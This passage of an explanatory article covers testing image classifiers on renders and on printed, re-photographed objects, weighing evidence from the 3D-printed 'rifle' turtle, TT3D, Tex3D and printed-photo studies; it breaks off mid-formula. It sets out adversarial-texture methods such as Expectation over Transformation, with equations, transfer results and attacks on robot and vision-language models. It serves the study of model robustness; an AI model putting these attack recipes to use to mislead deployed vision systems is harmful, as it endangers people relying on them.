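# Testing rendered failures of image classifiers on printed and re-photographed objects

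## What a physical test of a rendered failure can show

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows, such as "school bus" or "coffee mug". One way to find its mistakes is to build an object in 3D graphics software, turn it, light it and repaint it in thousands of ways, and collect the rendered pictures that get a wrong label. Some researchers then print the object or its surface pattern, or put a real object in a position that produced an error, and run the classifier on photographs of it. The practice has spread beyond classifiers. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) applies it to vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, in systems that monitor the inside of a car.

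### ImageNet and shortcuts

A classifier turns the pixels of a picture into a probability for each label in a fixed list, and its answer is the label with the highest probability. Many of the classifiers that researchers test with renders have exactly 1,000 labels because they were trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of over a million labelled photographs from the web. It was released in 2012 for the yearly competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid online workers looked at each candidate picture and confirmed that the named object was in it, without seeing any alternative label.

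Classifiers are scored on a separate set of 50,000 photographs. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled that set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the pictures deserved more than one label. The best classifier they tried, EVA-02, matched the original label on 91.3% of the pictures that contain an ImageNet object.

A "wrong" label is not always a mistake, because some ImageNet classes overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", for "computer keyboard" and "space bar", and for "coffee mug" and "cup". If a classifier labels a coffee mug "cup", that is a failure under strict scoring, though few people would object to the answer. A tester therefore has to decide beforehand which labels count as right.

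Some mistakes come from shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on pictures like those in training but fails under other conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. Photographs contain subtler shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can do well on cows by detecting grass, and then miss a cow on a beach.

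### What goes into a render

A render is an image that software computes from a description of a scene. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a scene by the object's shape (a mesh of small triangles), its texture (the flat images wrapped around the mesh), the background, the camera and the lighting. The pose adds six numbers, three for the object's position and three for its orientation.

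With everything else fixed, the search for a failing pose becomes an optimisation problem:

*w*\* = arg max over *w* of *f*ₜ(*R*(*w*))

*w* stands for the six pose numbers, *R*(*w*) for the render, and *f*ₜ for the probability that the classifier gives to some wrong label *t*. The simplest method is to draw poses at random and keep the ones that the classifier gets wrong. A more efficient method is to change each number slightly, measure how the probability of *t* changes, and move the object in the direction that raises it. A tester can use the same formula to search over lighting or texture.

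### Why a wrong label on a render is ambiguous

Suppose the search returns a render of a tilted coffee mug that the classifier labels a bucket. The tilt may be the cause, in which case the classifier would fail on any picture of a mug at that angle. Or the render may look unlike the training photographs, and the classifier would have correctly labeled a photograph of a real mug at the same angle. Researchers use the term "reality gap" for the differences between a render and a photograph of the same scene that affect a model's output.

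The gap between rendered and real images can be large enough to cause failures by itself. *VoLo* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, reports that object detectors often found nothing, or the wrong thing, in images of mugs, plates and baskets drawn by MuJoCo, a physics simulator with plain graphics. The same kinds of vision tool worked on scenes from a simulator with a photorealistic renderer. Renderers are known to have trouble with shiny materials. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) examines spacecraft images in which the renderer shades foil and metal with a formula chosen for speed, whereas real foil under a strong lamp produces hard shadow edges and saturated pixels.

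Better graphics narrow the gap between renders and photographs but don't close it, and a classifier's accuracy can be lower or higher on renders. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) used *3DB*, a testing framework built on the graphics program Blender, to render 16 household and sporting objects in easy poses on a white background. ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet classifier, correctly identified the mug in 13.4% of renders and 42% of ImageNet's mug photographs, but the lemon in 100% of renders and 76% of photographs.

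These pairs of figures do not isolate the effect of rendering, because the photographs show different mugs and lemons in ordinary surroundings. The lack of surroundings probably affects accuracy too. When Volkov and colleagues cropped real photographs down to their largest labelled object, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 80.6%.

Suppose a classifier labels a rendered mug "bucket". If a tester photographs a real mug at the same tilt, in the same light and against the same background, and the classifier labels it "bucket" too, the artificial look of the render cannot explain the second error. The tilt still could, as could anything else the two pictures share, such as a bare wall behind the mug.

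If the classifier labels the photograph correctly, the result is harder to interpret, because the render may have been at fault or the tester may have placed the mug badly. Alcorn and colleagues took renders that their classifier had labelled correctly and changed one pose number at a time. For a typical object, a change of about 8° in pitch was enough to produce a wrong label. A hand-placed mug can easily be off by a few degrees, and if the intended pose is close to the boundary between a wrong label and the correct one, that error could be enough to make the classifier label it correctly.

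### Found failures and made failures

The tilted mug is a found failure, because the search discovered an arrangement in which the classifier mislabels an unaltered mug. A made failure would leave the mug upright on the table and change its glaze. An optimiser would adjust the colours of the pattern until the classifier labelled the mug "bucket", and someone would then print that pattern on a real mug. The patterned mug would be an adversarial example, an input altered by optimisation so that a model mislabels it. Alcorn and colleagues make the same distinction between their own work, which moved objects and left their textures alone, and earlier work by Athalye and colleagues, who optimised textures, including that of a famous 3D-printed turtle, to mislead a classifier from many camera angles.

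Photographing the tilted mug shows whether an ordinary object gets a wrong label when nobody has interfered with it, which is relevant to accidents. Photographing the patterned mug shows whether the pattern still causes a wrong label after a printer has reproduced its colours imperfectly, the mug's surface has curved it and a camera has blurred it. That result is relevant to sabotage and to how bad the worst case can get.

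There is also a reason to expect the two kinds to behave differently on the way out of the computer. A pose has six numbers. A texture has a colour value for every point of the surface, so an optimiser has far more room to exploit fine detail that exists in the render and nowhere else. (Six numbers go further than one might think, though. By random posing alone, Alcorn and colleagues got their 30 objects misread as 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels.)

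The meaning of a null result depends on the failure being tested. If the tilted mug's failure doesn't appear in the photograph, the render may be inaccurate or the mug may have been placed incorrectly. If the patterned mug's failure doesn't appear, the printing process may also be at fault, and the classifier may still be just as vulnerable to a better print.

Researchers also usually score made and found failures differently. They often report made failures as an attack success rate, which is the share of images on which the pattern works, among those the model handled correctly without it. Found failures have no pattern to remove, so they lack this baseline. If a glaze works in 60% of photographs and 60% of a set of tilts fail again, the two percentages measure different things.

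### Four outcomes of a matched pair

The evidence for found failures comes in matched pairs, each with one render and one photograph of the same arrangement. The model can be right or wrong on each image, which gives four possible outcomes, and Sorokin and Friedl sort their results by these outcomes. The table adds two invented sets of 100 pairs, all showing a mug.

| Model on the render | Model on the photograph | What the pair suggests | Set A | Set B |
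|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No failure in either | 55 | 83 |
| Wrong | Wrong | The failure reappears | 30 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | A false alarm, or a poor match | 10 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | A failure that rendering missed | 5 | 7 |

The reappearance rate is the share of rendered failures that recur in the matching photographs. In set A, 30 of the 40 rendered failures recurred, a rate of 75%. In set B, 2 of 10 recurred, a rate of 20%. Leclerc and colleagues report this quantity under the name "negative predictive value".

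The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which the model is right both times or wrong both times. It is (55 + 30)/100 = 85% in set A and (83 + 2)/100 = 85% in set B.

So a high agreement rate can occur alongside a very low reappearance rate. In set B the model is right about nine times in ten on both kinds of picture, so its results on the two would agree most of the time even if they were unrelated. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, face the same problem when they compare the errors of people and networks, and their correction also applies here. If the accuracies are *p* and *q*, the agreement expected by chance is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). For set A, with accuracies of 60% and 65%, that is 53%. For set B, with 90% and 91%, it is 83%, which leaves hardly any agreement to attribute to the renders.

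A reappearance rate also needs a baseline. ResNet-18 fails on 58% of ImageNet's mug photographs, so many mug failures would "reappear" even if the tester photographed mugs at random. The natural baseline is the model's error rate on photographs whose renders it classified correctly. In set A, the model is wrong on 5 of those 60 photographs, or 8%, so the 75% reappearance rate is far above the baseline.

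The agreement rate also depends on how the tester picks the pairs and what counts as one comparison. When Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt rendered studio scenes with real objects, they chose equal numbers of passing and failing renders for each object. With that choice, set A would score 83% and set B 56%. Sorokin and Friedl count each feature of the car scene (seat belt, suitcase, phone and so on) separately, so a picture with one disputed feature out of twelve still adds eleven agreements.

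The last row of the table is easy to neglect because a search that only follows up rendered failures never fills it. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports 28 such cases, in which disturbances that looked harmless in simulation made the physical robot leave its permitted area. Simulation had caught only 67% of the disturbances that caused failures in reality. That figure should not be carried over to classifiers, because friction and motors affect a moving robot but not a still photograph. Still, a set of renders with no failures is weak evidence that the real object is safe.

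### What a reappearance leaves open

A failure that reappears is real in the sense that the model mislabels a photograph of a physical object, but its cause may be something other than the pose. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that ResNet-18 did worse on the mug whenever the inside was visible. They suspected the mug's contents rather than the viewing angle, because mugs in ImageNet photographs usually have coffee in them. To test this, they rendered different mixtures of water, milk and coffee into the mug, using only views that showed the inside. The prediction stayed the same across all the liquids in only 20.7% of the views. The model was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and diluting the coffee with water or milk moved the predictions towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle".

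Photographing an empty mug from above would have confirmed the failure, but the viewing angle would still have seemed to be the cause. Geirhos and colleagues warn more generally that different rules can produce the same answers on a given set of pictures, so only a test where the rules give different answers can show which one a network uses.

When a rendered failure reappears in a physical test, the test does not show how often the condition occurs in ordinary life. Alcorn and colleagues sampled rotations uniformly from all possible ones, and Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, was right on a median of 3.09% of the resulting renders per object. On upright views of the same 30 objects, like those people usually photograph, it was right 83% of the time. Both figures are correct, but they describe different populations of pictures, and upside-down school buses are rare in ordinary photographs.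 Turning a list of reappearing failures into a risk estimate requires a separate estimate of how often each arrangement occurs.

Other models may or may not share the failure. Alcorn and colleagues found that AlexNet, an older classifier trained on the same photographs, missed 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence. This is weak evidence of a common weakness, because AlexNet also missed 99.67% of randomly chosen poses. The result for YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection, is stronger evidence because it missed 75.5% of the same kind of pose but only about 19% of poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly.

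Ollikka and colleagues tested later systems on rendered objects in odd positions, with two labels to choose from each time. The best of five vision networks reached 70.1% on the rotated objects, where guessing would give 50%, and versions of GPT-4 and Claude from 2024 also did clearly worse than on upright ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, close to the 98.9% of human viewers with unlimited time. All of these comparisons used renders, so a shared weakness on artificial-looking pictures could be mistaken for a shared weakness on odd poses. Photographs would remove that doubt with little extra work, since a tester can run the same picture through many models.

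## 3D-printed objects: the turtle, the baseball and later prints

The best-known physical test of a deliberately constructed failure used a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier usually labelled "rifle". Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) explained in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* how they made the turtle and a baseball that the same classifier tended to label "espresso".

Earlier attackers had mostly altered flat photographs until the classifier gave a chosen wrong label, called the target. Kurakin and colleagues had shown that the effect could survive printing if the camera faced the page almost squarely, but a different angle or distance often removed it. *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), a blog post by the turtle's makers, labsix, shows an altered photograph of a tabby cat that is labelled "guacamole", and a slight rotation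 restores the label "tabby cat". This fragility matters more for a solid object, because the camera can be on any side of it.

### Optimising a texture for many views at once

Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by optimising the texture for its average effect over many random views, a method they named Expectation over Transformation (EOT). For each view, software renders the object in a random pose and may also distort the image a little, as a camera or a printer would. The optimiser looks for the texture *x*′ that maximises

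E over *g* of [ log *P*(*y* | *g*(*x*′)) − λ ‖LAB(*g*(*x*′)) − LAB(*g*(*x*))‖₂ ]

*x* is the original texture, *y* is the target label, and *g* is one random view, so *g*(*x*′) is a picture of the object with its new texture. E is the average over views.

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target. This logarithm is a large negative number when the probability is close to zero, so a single view with such a probability lowers the average a lot. The method therefore favours textures that work reasonably well from every viewpoint.

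The second term penalises visible change, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty compares the two renders rather than the two textures because a viewer would see the render. It uses LAB, which represents colours as numbers so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person.

Suppose the turtle can be viewed only from the left, from above or from the right. The table gives invented probabilities of "rifle" for three textures.

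| Texture | Left | Above | Right | Mean log-probability | Mean colour distance | Score with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0 | −6.91 |
| A | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −2.31 | 2 | −2.51 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.43 | 5 | −0.93 |

An attacker who looked only at the left view would choose A, whose probability there is 0.98, compared with 0.70 for B. Over all three poses B does much better, even though it changes the turtle's colours more. B's probability is above one half in every pose, so the classifier would label it "rifle" each time, but it would label A "rifle" only from the left. If λ is above about 0.63, though, the colour penalty outweighs B's advantage and A has the better score.

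To improve a texture, the optimiser needs to know how each colour value in it affects the picture. Athalye and colleagues used the fact that, once the pose and everything else about the view are fixed, a simple render is a linear function of the texture:

*g*(*x*) = *Mx* + *b*

Each row of the matrix *M* corresponds to one pixel of the render and holds the weight of each texture point in that pixel's colour. The vector *b* holds whatever doesn't depend on the texture, chiefly the background. If a pixel takes 75% of its colour from a texture point with brightness 0.4 and 25% from a neighbour with brightness 0.8, its brightness is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. Raising the first point by 0.1 would raise the pixel by 0.075. Points on the far side of the turtle have zero weight, so optimising for this view alone wouldn't change them.

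This saved the researchers from differentiating through a whole graphics program. They modified an ordinary renderer to output which texture point lay behind each pixel, built *M* and *b* from that, and used the classifier's response to work out how to change the texture. Each new pose needs a new *M* and *b*, which takes time, so up to 32 of the 40 views averaged in each optimisation step could be reused from the step before.

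### The simulated objects

The classifier was Inception-v3, which correctly classifies 78.0% of ImageNet's test photographs. Athalye and colleagues took ten 3D models (a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi) and drew 20 random target labels for each, giving 200 pairs of object and target. For each pair they optimised a texture, trying four values of λ, then rendered the result in 100 new random poses.

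On average, Inception-v3 gave the target label in 83.4% of poses and a correct label in 1.1%. The standard deviation across the 200 pairs was 21.7 percentage points, with a long tail of textures that worked much less often. With the original textures, the classifier gave the target label in 0.01% of poses, so chance explains practically none of the effect. It was correct in only 68.8% of those poses, probably because they included unusual rotations like those Alcorn and colleagues later tested.

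The same method did better on flat pictures. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target label, and allowed rotations of up to 22.5° either way, along with changes of size, position and brightness. The classifier gave the target label to 96.4% of the transformed pictures, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The average colour change per pixel was about a hundredth of that on the 3D objects, because a texture that has to work from every side needs a much stronger pattern.

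### Preparing a texture for the printer

For the printed objects, the researchers widened the range of views to include changes that a printer, a lamp or a camera might cause. The software drew each quantity at random from its range in the table, which gives colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What varies | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | any | any |
| Camera distance (model units) | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
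| Horizontal and vertical shift | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Plain background colour, per channel | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Brightness, added | no range listed | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | no range listed | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, added | none | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | none | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Camera noise (standard deviation) | none | 0 to 0.1 |

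The colour ranges are wide. If the software multiplies first and then adds, the channel errors alone could turn a red value of 0.5 into anything from 0.20 to 0.80. A texture that still works despite these errors can't depend on exact shades.

The researchers allowed this much error because they used a commercial colour 3D-printing service whose colours were visibly wrong and differed from one print to the next. An earlier attack on face recognition, which used printed spectacle frames, had corrected for the printer with a fixed map from intended to actual colours, but a fixed map doesn't help when the errors change between prints. Athalye and colleagues thought that a better printer, or a more detailed model of the printer's gamut (the set of colours it can reproduce), would have let them use a less visible pattern.

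### What the photographs showed

The researchers printed two altered objects, a turtle with the target class "rifle" and a baseball with the target class "espresso". Both targets were chosen at random. They took 100 photographs of each object and ran them through Inception-v3. For the turtle, any of ImageNet's five turtle classes counted as correct.

| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
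|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

They also printed both objects with their original textures. According to the paper's text, Inception-v3 labelled these control prints correctly in every photograph, but one caption gives the figure for the turtle as "nearly 100%". The paper describes the number of photographs only as "a large number of samples". Either result rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Inception-v3 can't recognise a 3D-printed turtle.

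The attack made the classifier report a rifle in 82% of the photographs of the turtle. If the aim is only to stop it from reporting a turtle, both columns of wrong answers count as successes, and the rate rises to 98%. The equivalent figure for the baseball is 90%.

Popular accounts of the turtle often overstate the result. The labsix post says that the classifier labels the turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint", and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, still describes it as misidentified "from virtually any perspective". But Inception-v3 gave a label other than rifle to 18 of the makers' own photographs of the turtle. The post also says that the baseball is classified as an espresso "at every angle", but 41 of the makers' photographs of it received a different label.

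The post adds that the objects were still classified as the target in front of backgrounds that suited the real object instead, such as a baseball mitt behind the baseball classified as "espresso". The optimisation had used only plain coloured backgrounds, so this suggests that the texture could overcome some contrary evidence from the surroundings. The post shows photographs but gives no success rate.

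### Why 83.4% and 82% do not give a transfer rate

Comparing the simulated 83.4% with the turtle's 82% doesn't show that printing barely weakened the attack.

The 83.4% is an average over 200 textures whose individual results varied a great deal, while the 82% comes from one texture, the turtle's. The paper doesn't report how often that texture worked in renders, so the effect of printing it is unknown. Printing would have lowered its success rate by 17 points if it had worked in 99% of renders, and not at all if it had worked in 82%. Comparing only the baseball with the simulated average would suggest a loss of 24 points. The two physical figures also have several points of sampling error, since each is based on 100 photographs.

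The simulated textures were also tested under easier conditions, without the channel errors and camera noise in the table of ranges. The optimisation for the printed textures included both. Athalye and colleagues note that a wider range of conditions generally requires a stronger pattern, so the printed turtle probably had a more heavily altered surface than a typical simulated object.

The viewpoints also differed. In simulation, the software drew rotations evenly from all possible ones. For the photographs, someone walked round the object and moved up and down, and the researchers avoided calling the resulting views random. Inception-v3 correctly classified every photograph of the control prints but only 68.8% of the unaltered renders, so the photographed views may have been easier to recognise. The figure for renders covers all ten 3D models, however, and part of the difference may come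 from the eight besides the turtle and baseball. Easier views could have made the classifier more likely to choose the true label over the target, or they could have shown the altered surface more clearly and made the target more likely. The experiment can't distinguish between these effects.

Measuring a transfer rate would require matched pairs of renders and photographs. The researchers could have made them by estimating the camera's position in each of the 100 turtle photographs and rendering the turtle from there. They did show the more basic result that a texture optimised entirely on renders can control a classifier's output on photographs of a solid object from most directions, which was in doubt in 2017.

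### Does the texture contain a real cue?

Inception-v3's other mistakes on the altered objects were often related to the target label. After "rifle", its most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", in that order. When it did not label the baseball "espresso", it often chose "coffee" or "bakery".

One reading is that the texture contains a feature of real guns, perhaps a patch resembling a metal barrel or a wooden stock, and the classifier detects it. Inception-v3 would then be taking a shortcut, relying on surface patterns that usually accompany guns and neglecting the overall shape, which is plainly a turtle's. The near misses fit this reading, because there would be no reason for a pattern that exploited only a quirk of the "rifle" output to raise "holster" too.

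But the near misses could also arise because a classifier computes all of its labels from a shared set of internal features, and the labels for similar objects end up with similar weights on those features. Anything that raises the score for "rifle" will tend to raise the score for "revolver" too, even if the pattern responsible looks nothing like a gun. The near misses therefore show that the classifier treats the labels as related, but not that the pattern appears on actual guns.

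In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested whether people could see a resemblance between altered objects and the labels a machine gave them. They obtained 106 altered objects of ten kinds from Athalye and colleagues and showed each one to online volunteers as three renders from different viewpoints. They told the volunteers that a machine had classified the pictures, sometimes with surprising results, and asked them to guess which of two labels it had given. One was the machine's actual answer, and the other was the target label of a different object in the set. For an altered orange, the choices might be "power drill" and an unrelated label. Five photographs of the named thing appeared under each label.

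Zhou and Firestone showed each of 400 volunteers half of the objects, then excluded those who had not finished or had clicked through too fast, which left 368. Of these, 83% chose the machine's label more than half the time, and the machine's label was the more popular choice for 78% of the objects. Neither figure is the share of correct guesses, because someone who was right on 55% of the objects would count towards the 83% just as much as someone who was right on all of them.

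Most of the textures therefore carry some visible trace of their target, but it is less clear how much, because the experiment made the trace easy to detect. Zhou and Firestone used only objects that Inception-v3 had assigned to the target with over 95% confidence from at least three views, and showed the three strongest views. The alternative label was usually quite unlike the target, so a volunteer might have needed only a vague match in colour. In another experiment, with flat abstract patterns, Zhou and Firestone replaced the random alternative with the classifier's second choice, and the share of images for which people tended to choose the classifier's label fell from 94% to 71%. They did not repeat this harder test with the 3D objects, which they showed only as renders on a screen.

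Zhou and Firestone doubt that their volunteers spontaneously recognised the targets. They compare the effect to a cloud that looks like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A person can distinguish what something looks like from what it is, whereas a classifier with a fixed list of labels can only report the best match. This also seems the most plausible explanation for the turtle. Its shell may well resemble guns in some way, but "rifle" is still the wrong label for the photograph.

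To someone worried about accidents, a cue would matter only if ordinary turtles sometimes had it. The control print provides no evidence that they do, but it is only one turtle.

### TT3D and classifiers the attacker has not seen

Athalye and colleagues had full access to Inception-v3 when they made the turtle, and they tested photographs of it on the same classifier. Later researchers tested whether a print could also mislead a classifier whose inner workings the attacker had never seen. Huang, Dong and colleagues ran the largest such test in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023), using a method they call TT3D.

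Adjusting the colour at every corner of an object's mesh can fool one classifier in simulation, but the result transfers badly to others. Huang and colleagues applied this method to ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet classifier, with no limit on how far the colours could change. ResNet-101 gave the renders the target label in 99.90% of cases, but the highest rate among ten other classifiers was 8.73%. With so many colours to adjust separately, the optimiser had found patterns that affected ResNet-101 but had very little effect on the others.

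TT3D gives the optimiser less direct control. It first fits a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network that can render an object from new viewpoints, to photographs of the object from several sides. Huang and colleagues used a version that stores appearance information in a 3D grid and turns it into colours with a small network. They extracted a mesh from the fitted model, then optimised the grid and the small network instead of optimising the mesh's colours directly. They also let the corners of the mesh move slightly, and added penalties to keep the surface smooth and the object close to its original look. As in the turtle work, they used EOT, averaging over random poses, distances, contrast and blur.

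This lowered the success rate on ResNet-101 to 88.98%, but the ten other classifiers now gave the target label in 52% to 89% of renders. Those figures come from 100 objects with 100 random views each.

For the physical test, Huang and colleagues printed 20 objects, ten optimised against the classifier ResNet-101 and ten against another, DenseNet-121. They placed each object on a surface and walked round it for about 20 seconds, filming with a smartphone, which gave 200 frames. The underside was never visible. They repeated this with three backgrounds and ran the frames through all eleven classifiers. The table compares the physical results, averaged over the backgrounds, with the rendered ones. Each figure is the percentage of pictures that got the target label, and an asterisk marks the classifier the optimiser had access to.

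| Classifier tested | Optimised on ResNet-101: renders | Optimised on ResNet-101: prints | Optimised on DenseNet-121: renders | Optimised on DenseNet-121: prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 89* | 83* | 52 | 36 |
| DenseNet-121 | 89 | 75 | 97* | 82* |
| ResNet-50 | 79 | 58 | 71 | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | 79 | 78 | 60 | 38 |
| VGG-16 | 58 | 27 | 58 | 39 |
| VGG-19 | 52 | 31 | 50 | 37 |
| Inception-v3 | 55 | 56 | 44 | 35 |
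| EfficientNet-B0 | 59 | 30 | 41 | 33 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 58 | 47 | 45 | 35 |
| Swin-B | 70 | 68 | 55 | 61 |
| ViT-B/16 | 56 | 47 | 36 | 28 |

The prints worked in a little over 80% of frames on the classifiers that the optimiser had used, close to the turtle's 82%. On the ten classifiers it had not used, the average success rate fell from 65% of renders to 52% of frames for the ResNet-101 objects, and from 51% to 38% for the DenseNet-121 objects. The drop varied a lot between classifiers. On the ResNet-101 prints, VGG-16's rate halved, while Inception-v3's barely changed.

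The background made a large difference in some cases. ResNet-50 gave the target label in 42% of the frames of the ResNet-101 prints against one background and in 85% against another, so testing against only one background could have given a misleading result for that classifier.

Like the turtle's figures, these pairs don't give a transfer rate, because one column covers 100 objects and the other covers ten. The 6,000 frames behind each percentage are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because neighbouring frames in a video are almost identical and all 6,000 show the same ten objects.

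Huang and colleagues describe no control prints. This is a minor gap for the target label, because their targets were random ImageNet labels and the turtle experiments suggest that an unaltered object is almost never classified as a random target. The gap matters more for frames in which the classifier did not output the target label. Without controls, we can't tell whether a different wrong label in those frames came from the texture or from the print.

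Huang and colleagues also rendered the altered objects in two other graphics programs, without optimising them again. For the ResNet-101 objects, ResNet-101's rate of target labels fell from 89% to 84% in Blender and 61% in MeshLab. For the DenseNet-121 objects, DenseNet-121's rate fell from 97% to 89% in Blender and 75% in MeshLab. Moving to MeshLab lowered the rate more than moving to photographs of prints did. This comparison is rough because the sets of objects differ, but it suggests that a rendered failure can depend partly on the renderer that produced it. Checking a failure in a second renderer first is cheaper than printing the object.

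### Other printed objects

Researchers have also printed altered objects to mislead other kinds of systems. The success rates for these objects and for the turtle all measure different things.

In *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) changed an object's shape, but not its colour, to fool PointNet, a network that classifies objects from a point cloud, which is a set of positions on the object's surface. Earlier attacks had moved the points themselves. Turning the altered points back into a solid surface usually cut the success rate from 100% to under 10%, even before printing. Zhang and colleagues altered the surface directly and reached 90% in simulation. They then printed 15 of the successful shapes, 3D-scanned the prints, and found that 12 still misled PointNet.

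Of the tests on printed objects, this one comes closest to measuring a reappearance rate, because all 15 shapes were known failures beforehand. The rate was 80%, but the sample was very small. It can't be applied to photographs, because a scanner records shape and ignores the lighting and colour errors that affect a printed texture. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that Cao and colleagues also printed shapes to mislead LiDAR, the laser sensor on some self-driving cars.

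The success rate of a physical attack can depend a lot on how success is defined, as a test on faces shows. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) tested printed, textured pieces stuck on volunteers' faces to make a recognition device take each volunteer for a particular other person. The test covered 50 pairs of people, with a fixed camera in natural light. The device made the intended match in 33 cases, but only 23 of these also passed its anti-spoofing check, which is meant to detect masks and photographs.

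In the most recent test, *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language-action models, which move a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. They printed plain and altered versions of objects for the arm to pick up and place, and ran 100 trials of each task. With the altered textures, the robot failed in 67% to 68% of trials. In simulation, with changes of camera angle, rotation and position, it failed in 81% to 88%.

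A failed task is a less direct measure of an attack's effect than a wrong label, because a robot can drop a cup it has recognised correctly, and some failures would happen without an attack. In simulation, OpenVLA, one of four models that Chen and colleagues attacked, failed at 24% of tasks with unaltered objects, 31% with random noise on the objects and 88% with the optimised textures. The noise control shows that an unfamiliar surface alone does much less damage than the optimised textures.

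### How old the evidence is

The 82% figure comes from testing one turtle on Inception-v3, a classifier from 2015, and may be a poor guide to current systems. TT3D adds evidence from ten more classifiers, but the newest, Swin-B, dates from 2021.

Of the printed-object studies, only Tex3D includes a model from 2025 or 2026. In its simulations, the average failure rate of π0.5, a robot model from 2025, rose from 3% with unaltered objects to 69% with optimised textures. Nobody appears to have published a test of the leading general-purpose models from those two years on photographs of a whole altered print.

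Digital attacks give some reason to expect that such a print could work. *Laundering AI Authority* reports that images altered to mislead CLIP, a freely available family of models that match pictures with text, also misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. The attacker controlled every pixel of a flat picture, which is much easier than misleading a model with a printed object. *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack* (2024) alters 3D objects, stored as clouds of coloured blobs, so that renders of them mislead a version of CLIP, but its results cover only renders, not printed objects.

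A new test would need control prints as much as the old one did. For *Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining* (2026), researchers printed 100 unaltered objects from a public collection of 3D models and photographed each several times. Pretrained vision models often had trouble telling the objects apart, and combining predictions from several photographs of an object improved the results. Many printable designs are more unusual than a turtle or a baseball, so a wrong label on an altered print is little evidence that the alteration caused the error unless the same classifier labels an unaltered print of that object correctly.

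## Printed pictures, signs and patches photographed again

Many physical tests of deliberately caused failures use flat objects, such as an altered photograph printed on office paper, a stop-sign poster or a sticker. The attacker usually makes the digital version by changing the pixels of an existing photograph or pasting a pattern into it, rather than by rendering, so no software has to compute how light falls on a surface or how a texture wraps around a curve.

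Tests on flat prints use no renderer, which limits what they show about rendered objects. If an altered photograph stops misleading a classifier once it is printed and photographed again, the cause must be the printer, the paper, the lighting or the camera. The tests are therefore good evidence about the printing and photographing that every printed object goes through, but they can't show whether a renderer draws a turtle accurately. They also have little bearing on found failures, such as a misclassified tilted mug, because these involve no added pattern that printing could damage.

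### Printing altered photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2017), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, measured how often altered ImageNet photographs still misled Inception-v3 after printing. They altered the photographs in three ways, each with a limit ε on how far any colour value could move on a scale from 0 to 255. The simplest, the fast method, takes a single step:

*A* = *X* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*X*))

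*X* is the original picture, *A* is the altered one, and *J* is a measure of error that rises as the correct label becomes less probable. The method calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the error, then changes each value by the full ε in that direction. The basic iterative method changes each value by only 1 per step and recalculates the directions each time. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability for the original.

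The researchers printed altered and unaltered pictures side by side on an office printer, with a QR code in each corner of the sheet. They photographed the sheets by hand with a phone, in ordinary indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Software then used the QR codes to straighten each photograph and cut out the pictures at their original size. It discarded photographs in which it couldn't read a code, which usually removed 3% to 6% of the pictures.

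To score the results, Kurakin and colleagues defined a destruction rate:

*d* = Σ *C*(*X*) (1 − *C*(*A*)) *C*(*T*(*A*)) / Σ *C*(*X*) (1 − *C*(*A*))

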